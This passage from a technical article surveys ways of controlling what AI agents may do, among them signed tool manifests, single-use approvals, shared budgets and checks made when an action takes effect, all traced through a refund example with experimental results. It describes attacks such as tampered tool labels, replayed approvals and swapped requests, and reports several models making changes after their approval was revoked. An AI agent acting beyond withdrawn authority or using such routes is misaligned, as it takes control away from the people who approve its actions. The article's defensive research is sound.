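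Signing the tool descriptions prevents a different problem, tampering. In another test, Xu and colleagues changed the labels of 27 high-risk tools to make them look safer. A system that relied on unsigned labels accepted all 27, while one that required signed descriptions rejected them all. The signed descriptions also exposed all 27 tools when the researchers hid them inside generic-looking ones, a disguise that defeated systems that judged tools by their names or descriptive text. But a description that was wrong when it was signed will still pass the signature check.

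### The cost of exactness

Even a correct manifest can stop the agent from doing its job. Tong and colleagues measured this on 48 AgentDojo runs for each model, with no attack present. Under an exact manifest that allowed each action once, DeepSeek V4 Flash's completed runs fell from 41 to 20 (43.8 percentage points) and Qwen3 Max's from 42 to 25 (35.4 points). The 95% intervals for these drops are wide, at roughly 21 to 67 points and 15 to 58 points.

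The two models failed 51 protected runs between them, and 13 of these had also failed without protection. In 33 of the other 38, the agent called a listed function with arguments that didn't match the list. In the remaining five, it left out a required action three times, chose an unlisted action once, and tried to reuse a spent entry once. No authorised call failed because of an error in the tool or at the provider.

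Exact matching works poorly for tasks with several acceptable solutions. An agent might search a shorter calendar period than the one in the reference answer, or word an email differently, and still give the user what they wanted. But any change to the amount or account of a refund should need a new approval.

Tong and colleagues therefore tried looser, *typed* manifests. These let the agent fill in a marked blank with any non-empty text, split a batch of read-only lookups into smaller batches without adding anything, and ask for fewer results than the approved limit. One version allowed each entry to be used once, and another allowed three uses. Every accepted call still went through all of AID-Guard's checks and received its own single-use capability.

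| Manifest, in the second set of runs | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one use | 12 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| Typed, one use | 14 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Typed, three uses | 22 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

The typed form with three uses did best, but these results are hard to interpret. The model service had no way to fix a *seed*, the number that makes a model's random choices repeatable. With the same exact manifest, each model completed eight fewer runs in this set than in the first. That unexplained drop is almost as large as the improvement of ten runs for DeepSeek and nine for Qwen.

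Looser arguments alone helped little, which is also surprising because mismatched arguments had caused most of the earlier failures. Most of the gain appeared when the agent could use an entry three times. Agents may often make a slightly wrong call and then try again, in which case looser arguments would help only if the first attempt didn't use up the entry. The runs were too variable to test this explanation.

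None of the 864 attack episodes in this set caused an unsafe effect. But planted text rarely led even the unprotected models to cause harm, so the result is weak evidence that the looser forms are safe. They are dangerous for payments because an entry for a $500 refund with three uses permits $1,500 in refunds. A shop could keep exact, single-use approval for refunds and use the looser forms for searches and lookups. Tong and colleagues describe the exact manifest as a stress test and do not recommend it as a default.

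### Proof of intent in card payments

Payment companies face the same trade-off when shoppers ask agents to buy things for them. On 13 October 2026, American Express published Intent Intelligence, a framework that records what a customer has authorised before an agent buys anything. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* describes four stages. First, the customer approves instructions, such as the merchant and maximum budget. The system then creates an identifier and a *Proof of Intent Token* that represents the main limits. The token can be exchanged for a payment credential that replaces the real card number and works only within those limits. Finally, the card issuer can use the identifier and token to check the purchase and settle disputes.

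This is usually looser than CapLease's α, because the customer approves limits and the agent chooses a purchase that fits them. The conditions can be fairly elaborate. In an example from etailment's *American Express* (2026), the agent may buy travel insurance only after it has booked the flights. But the system can only check conditions that someone can define. According to the news site ABC Money, American Express plans to protect customers from charges caused by agents' errors, but may exclude purchases where the instruction used subjective terms such as "best" or "really nice".

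It is unclear whether anyone uses the framework yet. American Express said in October that it had no live integrations. On 13 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for some US subscribers, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* calls the wallet the first integration of American Express's Agentic Commerce Experiences, the developer kit that includes Intent Intelligence. The article says that each approval creates a record of what the user authorised, but not whether the wallet uses the Proof of Intent Token.

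The wallet currently ties each approval more closely to one exact purchase than the framework requires. The user reviews the items, the total and the card before every purchase, then confirms with a check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI expects users will eventually be able to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time.

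## Making sure an approval is spent only once

Matching a request to its approval does not limit how many times the request can succeed. If the shop refunds Ruiz twice, both payments may have the right recipient, amount and order number. Xu and colleagues call this failure *semantic replay*. An agent obtains fresh tokens for an approval and uses it more times than its budget allows, even if it never uses the same token twice.

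### How one approval pays twice

A common way to limit an approval is to issue a single-use token, a piece of data that the agent presents with its request and that the authorisation layer rejects if it sees it again. With the refund, this can go wrong as follows:

1. The manager confirms the refund once, and the issuer creates token z1.
2. The agent presents z1. The layer marks it as used, and the provider pays Ruiz $500.
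3. The provider's reply gets lost.
4. The agent asks for the refund again.
5. The issuer remembers only that z1 has gone. It finds that the refund is still a permitted action and creates z2.
6. The agent presents z2, which nobody has used before, and the provider pays another $500.

The single-use rule worked both times. But the issuer has no record of the manager's decision apart from the tokens, so it cannot detect that z1 and z2 represent the same decision.

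An idempotency key alone does not ensure that an approval is spent only once, because two requests with different keys can still draw on the same permission (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*).

Lost replies are only one reason an approval might be spent more than once. Xu and colleagues list seven failures, including races between workers, reused confirmations and crashes. Keeping a record of used tokens prevents only one of them, the reuse of an old token.

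One study tested how often agents propose an action again when its outcome is uncertain. It gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and messages, and paired each action with four kinds of uncertain outcome. Running each combination of model, action and outcome three times produced 10,152 trajectories. In 4,036 of them (39.8%), the agent proposed an equivalent action again.

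| What the agent experienced | Share of runs with a repeated request |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

In every run, something had already gone wrong or been interrupted, so the overall rate does not estimate how often agents repeat payments in ordinary use. The problem does not seem peculiar to one model, as the rates for the three families ranged from 36% to 44%. I don't expect better models to remove it, because asking again is often sensible when no answer comes. An issuer that tracked only tokens gave out a new one for every repeated request.

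### One record for each decision

CapLease acts only after a separate gate has decided that the refund is allowed. It then stores a record of the decision:

r = (σ, e, b, χ, t₁, t₂, ν)

Here σ, e and b are the action, confirmation and budget that define an approval, and χ is the execution context. The approval is valid from time t₁ to time t₂, and ν is a permanent number for the record.

The database allows only one record for each pair of σ and e. So when the agent asks again after the lost reply, even from a new session, CapLease returns the existing record with no new budget. If another worker takes over the refund and needs different permissions, CapLease must update or narrow the context of the old record, or the manager must confirm again.

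Each permitted use has its own slot in the record, so the refund to Ruiz has one. A slot normally passes through three states:

| State | What it means for the refund | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The use is available and no worker has taken it | A worker prepares it, or the manager revokes it |
| Prepared | A worker has reserved the use and may have sent the request | The worker retries under the same key, or CapLease receives a valid receipt |
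| Committed | CapLease has checked the provider's receipt | Nothing; the use has gone |

"Committed" here describes CapLease's own records. The provider may have made the payment lasting some time earlier, while the slot was still Prepared.

A worker moves the slot from Issued to Prepared by compare-and-swap, so only one worker can take it. The same step creates the idempotency key for the payment:

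k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool)

H is a hash function, which turns its input into a short fingerprint, ‖ joins the parts, and j identifies the slot. For the only slot of record 12, the key would be the fingerprint of "12", "1" and the name of the refund tool. The formula contains no token, time or session, so any worker that picks up the refund later computes the same key. If the manager had approved three identical refunds, their slots would have different keys, so the provider would not mistake the second for a repeat of the first.

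CapLease records "Prepared" before the worker contacts the provider, so a crash just after sending cannot leave the use marked as available. If the reply is lost, the slot stays Prepared and the worker retries with the same k.

Revocation goes through the same database. If the manager's withdrawal arrives before a worker prepares the slot, no worker can prepare it. If it arrives afterwards, the refund continues under its existing key. Xu and colleagues raced revocation against preparation 50 times for each of the 282 actions and found no case in which a revoked slot went ahead.

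### Why the count stays within the budget

The argument that CapLease respects the manager's limit is a chain of three inequalities:

effects ≤ admissions ≤ issues ≤ budget

"Issues" counts the slots that CapLease makes available, "admissions" counts those that workers prepare, and "effects" counts the payments that the provider makes. Reading from the right:

- Issues cannot exceed the budget, because each decision has one record and that record has at most b slots.
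- Admissions cannot exceed issues, because compare-and-swap lets each slot leave the Issued state only once.
- Effects cannot exceed admissions, because every retry of a slot carries the same key and the provider acts on each key at most once.

The last step fails if the provider ignores keys. CapLease could issue one slot and admit it once, but the worker might still send the request twice, and Ruiz would receive $1,000 even though CapLease's database was correct. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with a provider that did not recognise repeated requests. When the provider acted but its receipt did not arrive, the retry caused a second effect.

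The same step can fail once the provider's copy of the key expires. If the slot is still Prepared by then, another attempt could repeat the payment even with the correct k.

The other two steps depend on the authorisation layer. They require the database to be *linearizable*, which means simultaneous operations behave as if they happened one at a time, in an order consistent with when they took place. They also depend on the conditions already described for the ledger, the confirmation identifiers and the matching of equivalent requests.

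### What stopped replay in the tests

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with four other defences on 282 scripted workflows. Progent checks calls against rules, and PACT tracks the origin and authority of each argument. AIRGuard (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the user's task and the organisation's policy justify an action. SUDP (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) keeps passwords and other secrets away from the agent and uses them only under a grant for one exact operation.

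The workflows tried to carry out an unauthorised action, change the details of an approved one, obtain a fresh token for a spent approval, and use the same token twice. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| System | Unauthorised action | Changed details | Fresh token | Same token twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority checks only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CapLease's counting only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
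| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority checks and CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows show that checking authority and counting uses are separate jobs. CapLease's counting on its own let through every unauthorised action because it relies on something else to judge the request first.

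The 100% rates for Progent, PACT and AIRGuard look worse than they are, because none of these systems was designed to count how often an agent uses an approval. AIRGuard keeps a history of actions, but it searches that history for dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network. That search would not flag a second refund that fits the task as well as the first.

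SUDP's 100% needs more qualification. In Yu and colleagues' protocol, the user's device signs the exact operation together with a fresh random number, and the component holding the secret accepts that number only once. The signed operation also states how many times the component may carry it out. A second grant therefore requires a second signature. Xu and colleagues still count the second grant under the original confirmation. This seems to fit a deployment where software signs again without asking the manager, which SUDP permits because the authorising party can itself be an agent. If the manager signs every grant herself, a second grant is closer to a second approval, though she could still sign it by mistake if nobody tells her that the first refund may have gone through.

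CapLease also held up when Xu and colleagues killed and restarted it under 12,000 schedules covering 12 points of failure. With a provider that honoured keys, no spent approval became usable again, no slot was open to two admissions, and no effect happened twice. All prepared and committed operations remained recoverable. In another 7,896 tests, with budgets of one, two, five and ten uses, CapLease never exceeded a limit. It also let legitimate agents use their full budgets in all 1,128 configurations, so it did not stay within the limits by refusing everything. These results are strong for the failures the researchers chose, but they all assume a trustworthy database.

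The most informative comparison for CapLease is the Server Ledger, a plain server-side version of the same idea. CapLease gives the agent a signed copy of the record, which other components can read and check. The Server Ledger keeps the details on the server and gives the agent only an authenticated reference to the record. Both use the same database rules, and both prevented every replay in the matched tests.

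The protection therefore comes from the stored state. A signed token can prove what the manager approved, but not whether somebody has already used the approval elsewhere. The signed copy may still be convenient when one team runs the component that approves actions and another runs the component that carries them out. A shop with one central service could omit it without losing protection against replay.

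Refusing a repeat can leave the agent stuck, so the form of the refusal matters too. On 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 without structured feedback, 37 when refusals included it, and 55 when the agents also used the reason given for the refusal to plan their next step.

### AID-Guard's three checkpoints

AID-Guard stores its state in a similar way but splits the decision across three checkpoints: bind, issue and claim. Tong and colleagues separate them because the facts behind an approval can change between steps. A request that passes one checkpoint must still pass the checks at the next.

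Before the first checkpoint, AID-Guard evaluates the proposed refund against the signed manifest. If the evaluation is favourable, AID-Guard issues only a reference number, which reserves nothing and gives the agent no way to pay.

| Checkpoint | What it checks | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Bind | The approval is active; the agent's identity, the sources of the values, the policy and the deployment's boundary are still valid | A link between this evaluation, the agent's session and one transaction |
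| Issue | The earlier facts still hold; any required confirmation matches this exact request; a use remains and no conflicting capability exists | The spent confirmation, one reserved use, one capability and a snapshot of the decision |
| Claim | The approval, session, capability, reservation and request are all current and match; the registered holder has signed | The capability as claimed and the reservation as in flight |

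At the bind checkpoint, an evaluation can enter only one transaction, so the agent cannot use one favourable evaluation of Ruiz's refund to start two refunds.

The issue checkpoint uses up the manager's confirmation, reserves one use from the manifest and creates the capability in a single database transaction, so either all three happen or none do. The database therefore never records that the manager has confirmed while the confirmation is still free for an attacker to attach to something else. If the agent starts again and obtains a new evaluation for the same refund, the checkpoint rejects it because the manifest has no uses left.

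To claim a capability, the agent's side needs a short-lived invitation from the adapter. The capability's holder signs this invitation together with the request and session details. AID-Guard then uses compare-and-swap to change the capability's state from issued to claimed, so only one of several simultaneous claims can succeed.

Replies can also get lost between the agent and AID-Guard. If a worker exactly repeats a step that the database has already completed, AID-Guard reloads the stored result. For example, repeating the issue step returns the original capability and reserves nothing more. A process restarted after a crash reads the same records and doesn't rely on anything that was in memory.

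This caution can make an approval unavailable even when no money has moved. In one test, a request passed the claim checkpoint but failed a check on the provider credential. AID-Guard sent nothing to the provider, yet the use still counted against the approval until recovery.

There is less evidence for the single-use rule than for CapLease. Tong and colleagues explored a model of the checkpoints that followed a single approval for at most six steps. Its 199 reachable states included exact retries, reused confirmations and exhausted budgets. When they removed the rule from the working system, no extra effect occurred, because the provider's own idempotency check still caught the repeat. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the rule is unnecessary. A provider that recognises repeats by their key would not catch a second request with a different key.

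### Sharing a budget with subagents

An agent often passes part of its work to subagents, so several programs may draw on one approval. Narrowing what each subagent may do does not limit how many times they use the approval in total. If one refund remains, the agent can give two subagents the same narrow permission to issue it, and both may try.

CapLease treats delegation as a transfer. The agent can create a child context with a smaller budget, a narrower scope or an earlier expiry, but the child keeps the original action and confirmation. Creating the child reserves or uses up an amount of the parent's budget equal to the child's. If an agent has permission for two refunds and gives one to a subagent, it has one left. Xu and colleagues tested delegation to a subagent, delegation onwards from that subagent, and attempts to alter the delegated permission, each on 282 actions, and found no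 violations.

In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a subagent's limit can be no higher than its parent's, and everything the parent has already used counts against the subagent's limit. For example, if the limit is two irreversible actions and the parent has taken one, the subagent can take at most one. This enforces the limit along a single chain of delegation, but two subagents that start together might each treat the same remaining action as available. The system must therefore handle their requests one at a time and record each use before the action happens.

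In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) shows how easily programmers get this wrong. His experiment limited spending on language model calls, but the race is the same as for refunds. Three subagents shared a budget of 60 units, and each call used 23. In the careless version, each subagent checked the budget, made its call and only then recorded the units used. All three checked before any had recorded its use, so together they spent 69 units in each of 30 trials.

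A version that locked the counter and reserved an estimated 31 units before each call never overspent, but it admitted only one subagent although the budget could have covered two calls. When Khan divided the 60 units into three fixed shares of 20, no subagent could start because each share was below the estimate. With a budget of 100, all three could start and stay within the limit. The trials were almost deterministic, so the result of 30 out of 30 shows how the race works but is little evidence of how often it occurs. His catalogue of real overspending includes 11 incidents of this kind.

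Locks and fixed shares still leave a problem when replies get lost. Zhu and Wang describe a grant that allows two payments, with one given to subagent A and one to subagent B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply does not arrive.
3. The controller assumes that A has failed and returns A's unused payment to the shared budget.
4. B receives the returned payment and makes it.
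5. A's original payment goes through.

The grant allowed two payments and the provider made three, although the controller never handed out more than two at a time. Zhu and Wang avoid this by requiring every unit of the budget to be in exactly one place:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + committed + forfeited = issued

After A's reply goes missing, one payment is committed and one is uncertain. That makes two, so none is available and B cannot have another. The "forfeited" category holds units that the system has given up on because their outcome may never be known. The user loses these units, but they can never be spent twice.

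Moving a unit between two databases requires similar care, since a single transaction usually cannot cover both. The sender marks the unit as in transit, and neither side can spend it until one shared record shows that the transfer was accepted or cancelled. A timeout does not count as either.

Subagents may also lose contact with one another. Suppose two subagents each have a copy of a counter that shows one payment remaining, and each uses it while the connection is down. When the copies merge, the counter may show zero, which looks correct even though two payments have gone out. Zhu and Wang prove that no design can leave a shared, unassigned payment available on both sides of a broken connection without risking that both will use it. Someone has to assign it to one side beforehand, and if that side doesn't need it, the other may have to wait.

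They support their proofs with checks of small models and with experiments in which two processes crashed while sharing a database. The checks detected a deliberately faulty version that returned budget after a timeout. Like CapLease, the design works only if the agent cannot reach the provider by another route and the provider handles repeated requests correctly.

### How much delay the checks add

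Xu and colleagues report that CapLease's path from issue through preparation to commitment takes 0.92 milliseconds on average, and 95% of runs finish within 1.41 milliseconds. Tong and colleagues report that a successful request with AID-Guard takes a median of 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds for the same request without protection. These figures do not show that CapLease is thousands of times faster.

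CapLease's figure covers its own issue, preparation and commit steps. AID-Guard's covers the full round trip in a local test setup, from the client through all three checkpoints to the simulated provider, including a final receipt. About 2.8 seconds went on starting the client, exchanging messages and checking their format, which the unprotected version also had to do.

The fairer figure for AID-Guard is the extra time, about 3.9 seconds at the median. In a separate set of 30 paired runs, the average increase was 3.8 seconds, which Tong and colleagues broke down as follows:

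| Part of the process | Share of the added time |
|---|---|
| Bind and issue checkpoints | 54.7% |
| Claim checkpoint | 15.0% |
| Final check and durable submission | 27.1% |
| Provider, receipt and other work | 3.2% |

They blame repeated authority checks and waiting for the database to save each step safely, and they had not optimised the prototype. A separate benchmark of the database alone, which is more comparable to the CapLease measurement, had a median of about 0.58 milliseconds per operation. With eight programs writing at once, the median barely changed, but the slowest 1% of operations took at least 105 milliseconds, up from 0.7 milliseconds with a single writer.

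For SUDP, Yu and colleagues measured 1.21 milliseconds for a complete protected call on one machine, against 0.45 milliseconds for a direct call. They used software in place of a real signing device. None of these measurements includes the time a manager needs to read and approve a request. An extra four seconds would hardly matter for a refund that she has to review anyway, but it would seriously burden an agent that makes hundreds of small calls.

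## Checking authority again when the action takes effect

After the claim checkpoint, the refund has a valid approval, a reserved use and a worker ready to send it. The manager can still withdraw her approval before the payment company acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives an example from software deployment. An agent prepares a new version of a program, and the owner then revokes the only approval for its release. The program file, the target server and the specification all stay the same. The deployment service confirms that the file is still at the expected version and releases it successfully, although nobody authorises the release any more.

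The version check could not detect the withdrawn approval because the approval service and the deployment service keep separate records, and only the approval had changed. Web services often offer the same limited protection through the If-Match header, which means "make this change only if the item is still at version 7". That check also passes if the approval has been withdrawn but the item is unchanged.

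An agent's authority can also shrink without anyone withdrawing an approval. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent that queues an order under version 41 of its authority. Before a worker submits the order, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the version number rises to 42. The last checkpoint before the order takes effect rejects it because it carries the old number. However, a single version number doesn't catch every change. If a compliance officer withdraws clearance for one $8,000 order, the agent's general limit remains $10,000, so the version number doesn't change. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype does not implement it.

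### Approvals that failed in real products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, which are public notices of flaws that the vendors have since fixed. They concern the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In every case, the product carried out an action that the user's approval or the operator's policy did not cover.

In 12 of the cases, nothing changed between the approval and the action. Cursor showed the user a command but hid its arguments. OpenClaw let an approval for one machine authorise a run on another. When users approved a plugin at a fixed version, Claude Code could instead install the latest code from a branch with the same name.

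In the other five, the approval still applied after something had changed. In OpenClaw, for example, an approved script could still run after somebody had rewritten it, and a queued action could go ahead after the operator had tightened the policy. Each vendor's fix checks one particular fact, and most of the fixes check it when the action runs.

The 17 advisories show that these failures occur in deployed software, but not how common they are. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro chose the set by fixed rules that left out several other kinds of flaw.

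Ordinary performance tests can miss actions an agent takes after its authority is revoked. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and revoked the agent's authority just before its first change to the database. Without protection, four of the five models made the unauthorised change in all three tasks. The benchmark still gave them full marks because its scorer checks only the final state of the database.

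### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is *commit-time authorisation*. At the moment the provider makes an effect lasting, at least one complete justification must authorise exactly that effect. A justification has up to five parts:

| Part | Condition | Example for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Live | The manager has not withdrawn her approval |
| Premises | Current | The order record is still at the version she saw |
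| Dependencies | Ready | The fraud check has finished |
| Binding | Bound to the exact effect | The recipient, amount and operation match her approval |
| Eligibility | Eligible | Nobody has cancelled the task that produced the request |

The grant and the binding are compulsory, and the policy for each kind of action decides which of the others apply. For a justification J and an exact effect c, the rule is:

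Valid(J, c) = Complete(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(J, c) ∧ Current(J) ∧ Ready(J) ∧ Bound(J, c) ∧ Eligible(J)

Authorised(c) = Valid(J, c) holds for at least one J

The symbol ∧ means "and". The last five conditions are those in the table. "Complete" means J contains every part the policy requires, and "trusted" means each part comes from a service entitled to supply it. "Coherent" means all the parts belong to the same justification.

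An action needs only one valid justification, so a stale one doesn't block it if another is still valid. If two managers separately approve Ruiz's refund and one changes her mind, the refund can still go ahead on the other's approval.

### Why parts of two approvals must not mix

The coherence condition prevents a mistake that Santos-Grueiro calls *evidence pooling*. Suppose somebody gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8. Somebody gives approval 4 for the new version and later revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3.

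| | Is the approval live? | Ticket version | Does it match the ticket now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | 7 | No |
| Approval 4 | No | 8 | Yes |
| Mixture of the two | Yes, from approval 3 | 8, from approval 4 | Yes |

A program that checks each fact separately would accept the mixture, because the live approval and the current version number are both genuine. But the only person whose approval still stands agreed to the change at version 7, and later edits to the ticket might have changed their mind.

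The same could happen with the refund. One manager approves it, and Ruiz then receives store credit, which updates the order record. A second manager approves the refund despite the credit, then withdraws that approval. The first manager's approval is still on file, but that manager never knew about the credit.

Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, requires each service to sign its evidence together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to. Pooling evidence from different justifications then fails because the identifiers don't match. He proved in Lean, a proof checker, that when the policy requires a version check, any justification the rule accepts contains a live approval given at the current version. The proof assumes that the services issue evidence honestly and never reuse an identifier. Pooling has so far appeared only in cases he constructed, and none of the 17 advisories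 involves it.

### Checking and acting in one step

CommitGate checks the evidence before the request reaches the provider, but an approval can disappear after that check. The provider therefore has to repeat the check in the same indivisible step that makes the change, for example while it holds a lock on the record.

Santos-Grueiro compared four arrangements on three small systems: a browser service, a ticket service and a service that coordinates several agents. Each system ran four authorised and four unauthorised cases.

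| Arrangement | Unauthorised actions that took effect | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Second look at the resource before writing | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Full check by the provider, in the same step as the write | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| CommitGate, then the same check by the provider | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Checking authority a second time failed whenever authority was lost between that check and the write. The provider's own check was as safe without CommitGate as with it, so the protection comes from checking and writing in one step. CommitGate is still useful for reporting which piece of evidence is missing and for applying one set of rules across several services. It is necessary for safety only if the provider relies on it for part of the check.

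A further Lean proof covers whole sequences of actions and shows that every recorded effect had a valid justification when it happened, as long as no write bypassed the protected provider and each check and its write formed a single step. The proof doesn't cover CommitGate's Python code or recovery after a crash.

### When approvals and resources have different owners

A lock on the ticket cannot stop another service from revoking the approval. When different services own the ticket and the approval, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation for the exact effect. Like the reservations in AID-Guard, it can be used only once, but it also expires after a short time, and the ticket service uses it up in the same step as the write.

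He tested this in 300 runs with separate approval and ticket services. An If-Match check let the change through whenever only the approval had changed. Reading both services again before writing caught approvals that had already lapsed but missed those revoked just after the reading. Only the reservation blocked the change in both cases, and every method allowed the legitimate changes. All the revocations in these runs came before the approval service would have issued the reservation.

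A revocation that comes later may not take effect at once. In a separate test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, with expiry at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the ticket service could still use the reservation at tick 12. It refused at tick 13. In general, the provider can act on a reservation for at most:

τ + 2ε

Here τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the largest error in either service's clock. With a lifetime of one second and clocks accurate to a millisecond, a revoked approval could remain usable for up to 1.002 seconds. Immediate revocation would require either reservations that the approval service can cancel or a commit that both services make together.

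Shortening the lifetime narrows this gap but causes more legitimate actions to expire. When 16 workers shared one client program, almost no actions finished within 100 milliseconds. On cloud machines with a separate program for each worker, about 96% finished within 100 milliseconds and over 99% within 300. These workers were changing different tickets. When all 16 tried to change the same ticket, only one succeeded, because its write changed the ticket's version and made the other 15 reservations out of date. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

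To use this method, the shop would need a payment company that can check a reservation and use it up in the same step as the payment.

### What agents do when an approval disappears

A simpler solution would be to tell the agent about the revocation and rely on it to stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 synthetic tasks. The instructions said that the agent could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact that the approval depended on. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to look up the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task through an unauthorised change.

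| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests, so its results come from a selected set of tasks.

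Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. Most of Qwen's failures with a notice happened because it sent the final change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only when the agent used it. GPT looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did in 12.

Failure rates were high without a signal, but in many of those runs the agent could not have discovered the change, so its failures there are weak evidence of poor judgement. However, 14 of the changes were visible through tools the agent already had, and GPT still completed 8 of those 14 tasks without authority, while Gemma completed 13.

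Santos-Grueiro also tested agents on longer programming tasks in OpenHands, an open-source platform for software agents. The agents had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it to a production repository. If they lost approval for production, the instructions allowed them to publish to a separate staging area. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each ran two tasks twice under each condition, for 12 runs per condition.

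When the publishing service checked only the state of the repository, all 12 runs published to production after approval had been revoked. The code passed its tests every time. With CommitGate and an authority check in the same step as publication, no revoked release reached production and all 12 approved ones did. After a silent revocation, the agents switched to staging in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. A capable agent can therefore still do useful work after a refusal, at least when its instructions name an alternative. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, so their runs provide little evidence.

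The results with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, make a stronger case for checking at the provider. LangChain's approval component pauses an agent's action until a person approves it, then runs the action without checking whether the approval or the facts behind it have changed. Across the five models, 23 test runs included a change made after approval but before the action ran, and LangChain carried out all 28 resulting writes without authority. CommitGate's adapter refused all 28 in matching runs. The model gets no turn between the change and the action, so even a perfectly obedient model could not have prevented these writes.

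One failure occurred without any interference from the researcher. All five models put two changes to the same ticket in one message, and both changes were approved at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, which made the second approval stale. LangChain applied the second change anyway, but CommitGate refused it. A drawback of this strictness is that a change to a field the agent had never read could also cause refusals, because the test policy tied each approval to the whole ticket.

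### AID-Guard's check at commit

Tong and colleagues build a similar final check into AID-Guard. Just before sending the refund, AID-Guard reloads the capability, the stored request, the owner of the reservation and the provider's contract from its records. It ignores any newer version of the request from the agent or another component, and sends only the request whose digest it recorded at the claim checkpoint. If the approval depends on something that can change at the provider, the provider must also enforce the approved version or hold a lock when it acts.

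Tong and colleagues ran 13 tests on the working system, changing one thing each time:

| What they tampered with | Tests |
|---|---|
| The link between the approval and the effect | 4 |
| The boundary between the agent and the trusted services | 3 |
| The provider address and credential | 2 |
| The identity of the server, session or deployment | 2 |
| Receipts and evidence after a legitimate effect | 2 |

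AID-Guard rejected the first 11 changes before they could cause an unauthorised effect. The last two altered evidence after the legitimate action had happened, so they could not have caused one, and the verifier correctly reported that evidence as invalid. Different checks caught different changes. Because the cases were few and all chosen by the designers, the tests show that the checks work as intended but not how well they would withstand a determined attacker.

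The *composition study* tested whether AID-Guard adds anything to defences that act earlier. Tong and colleagues took legitimate actions produced by an ordinary AgentDojo agent and by agents using Spotlighting, CaMeL and Progent. They then attacked each action after the earlier defence had finished with it, in five ways:

- replacing the request after authorisation
- replacing the user or session
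- replaying the authority in another session
- changing the scope of the action just before commit
- reusing an idempotency key with different contents

The study tested 20 attacks, but only five were distinct, each repeated with four sources of actions. Without AID-Guard, 12 attacks produced an unsafe effect, four produced a duplicate, and the provider rejected the other four. AID-Guard blocked all 20 and preserved all eight legitimate runs, four of which were exact retries after a lost reply. The results don't show whether AID-Guard is better than the earlier defences, because the attacks came at a stage those defences were not built to cover.

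Removing one protection at a time gives better evidence for the final check. When the binding at commit was removed, replaced requests and changes of scope took effect, and nothing at the provider caught them.

### What withdrawing an approval can stop

Checking authority again at commit gives the manager more time to change her mind, but every design has a point after which withdrawing authority is too late to stop the action.

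| Design | A withdrawal stops the refund if it comes before |
|---|---|
| CapLease | A worker prepares the slot |
| AID-Guard, when the provider shares its transaction | The joint commit of approval and payment |
| AID-Guard, when the provider is separate | AID-Guard records the request as submitted |
| CommitGate, one owner | The provider's write |
| CommitGate, separate owners | The approval service issues the reservation |

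A payment company would normally be a separate provider, in which case AID-Guard checks the approval one last time in the transaction that records the request as submitted and places it in an *outbox*, a stored list of messages to send. If the manager's withdrawal reaches the database before that transaction, AID-Guard rejects the submission. If it arrives afterwards, AID-Guard creates no further authority under the approval, but it does not recall the request. The reservation stays in place until reconciliation determines the outcome.

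In the earlier example, a refund was queued at 10:00 and sent at 10:05, although the manager withdrew her approval at 10:02. A final check stops this payment if the refund was still waiting for a worker to submit it. If AID-Guard had already recorded the refund as submitted at 10:00, the withdrawal comes too late, even though the message has not yet been sent. An operator who wants withdrawals to take effect should therefore keep the outbox short and send its contents quickly.

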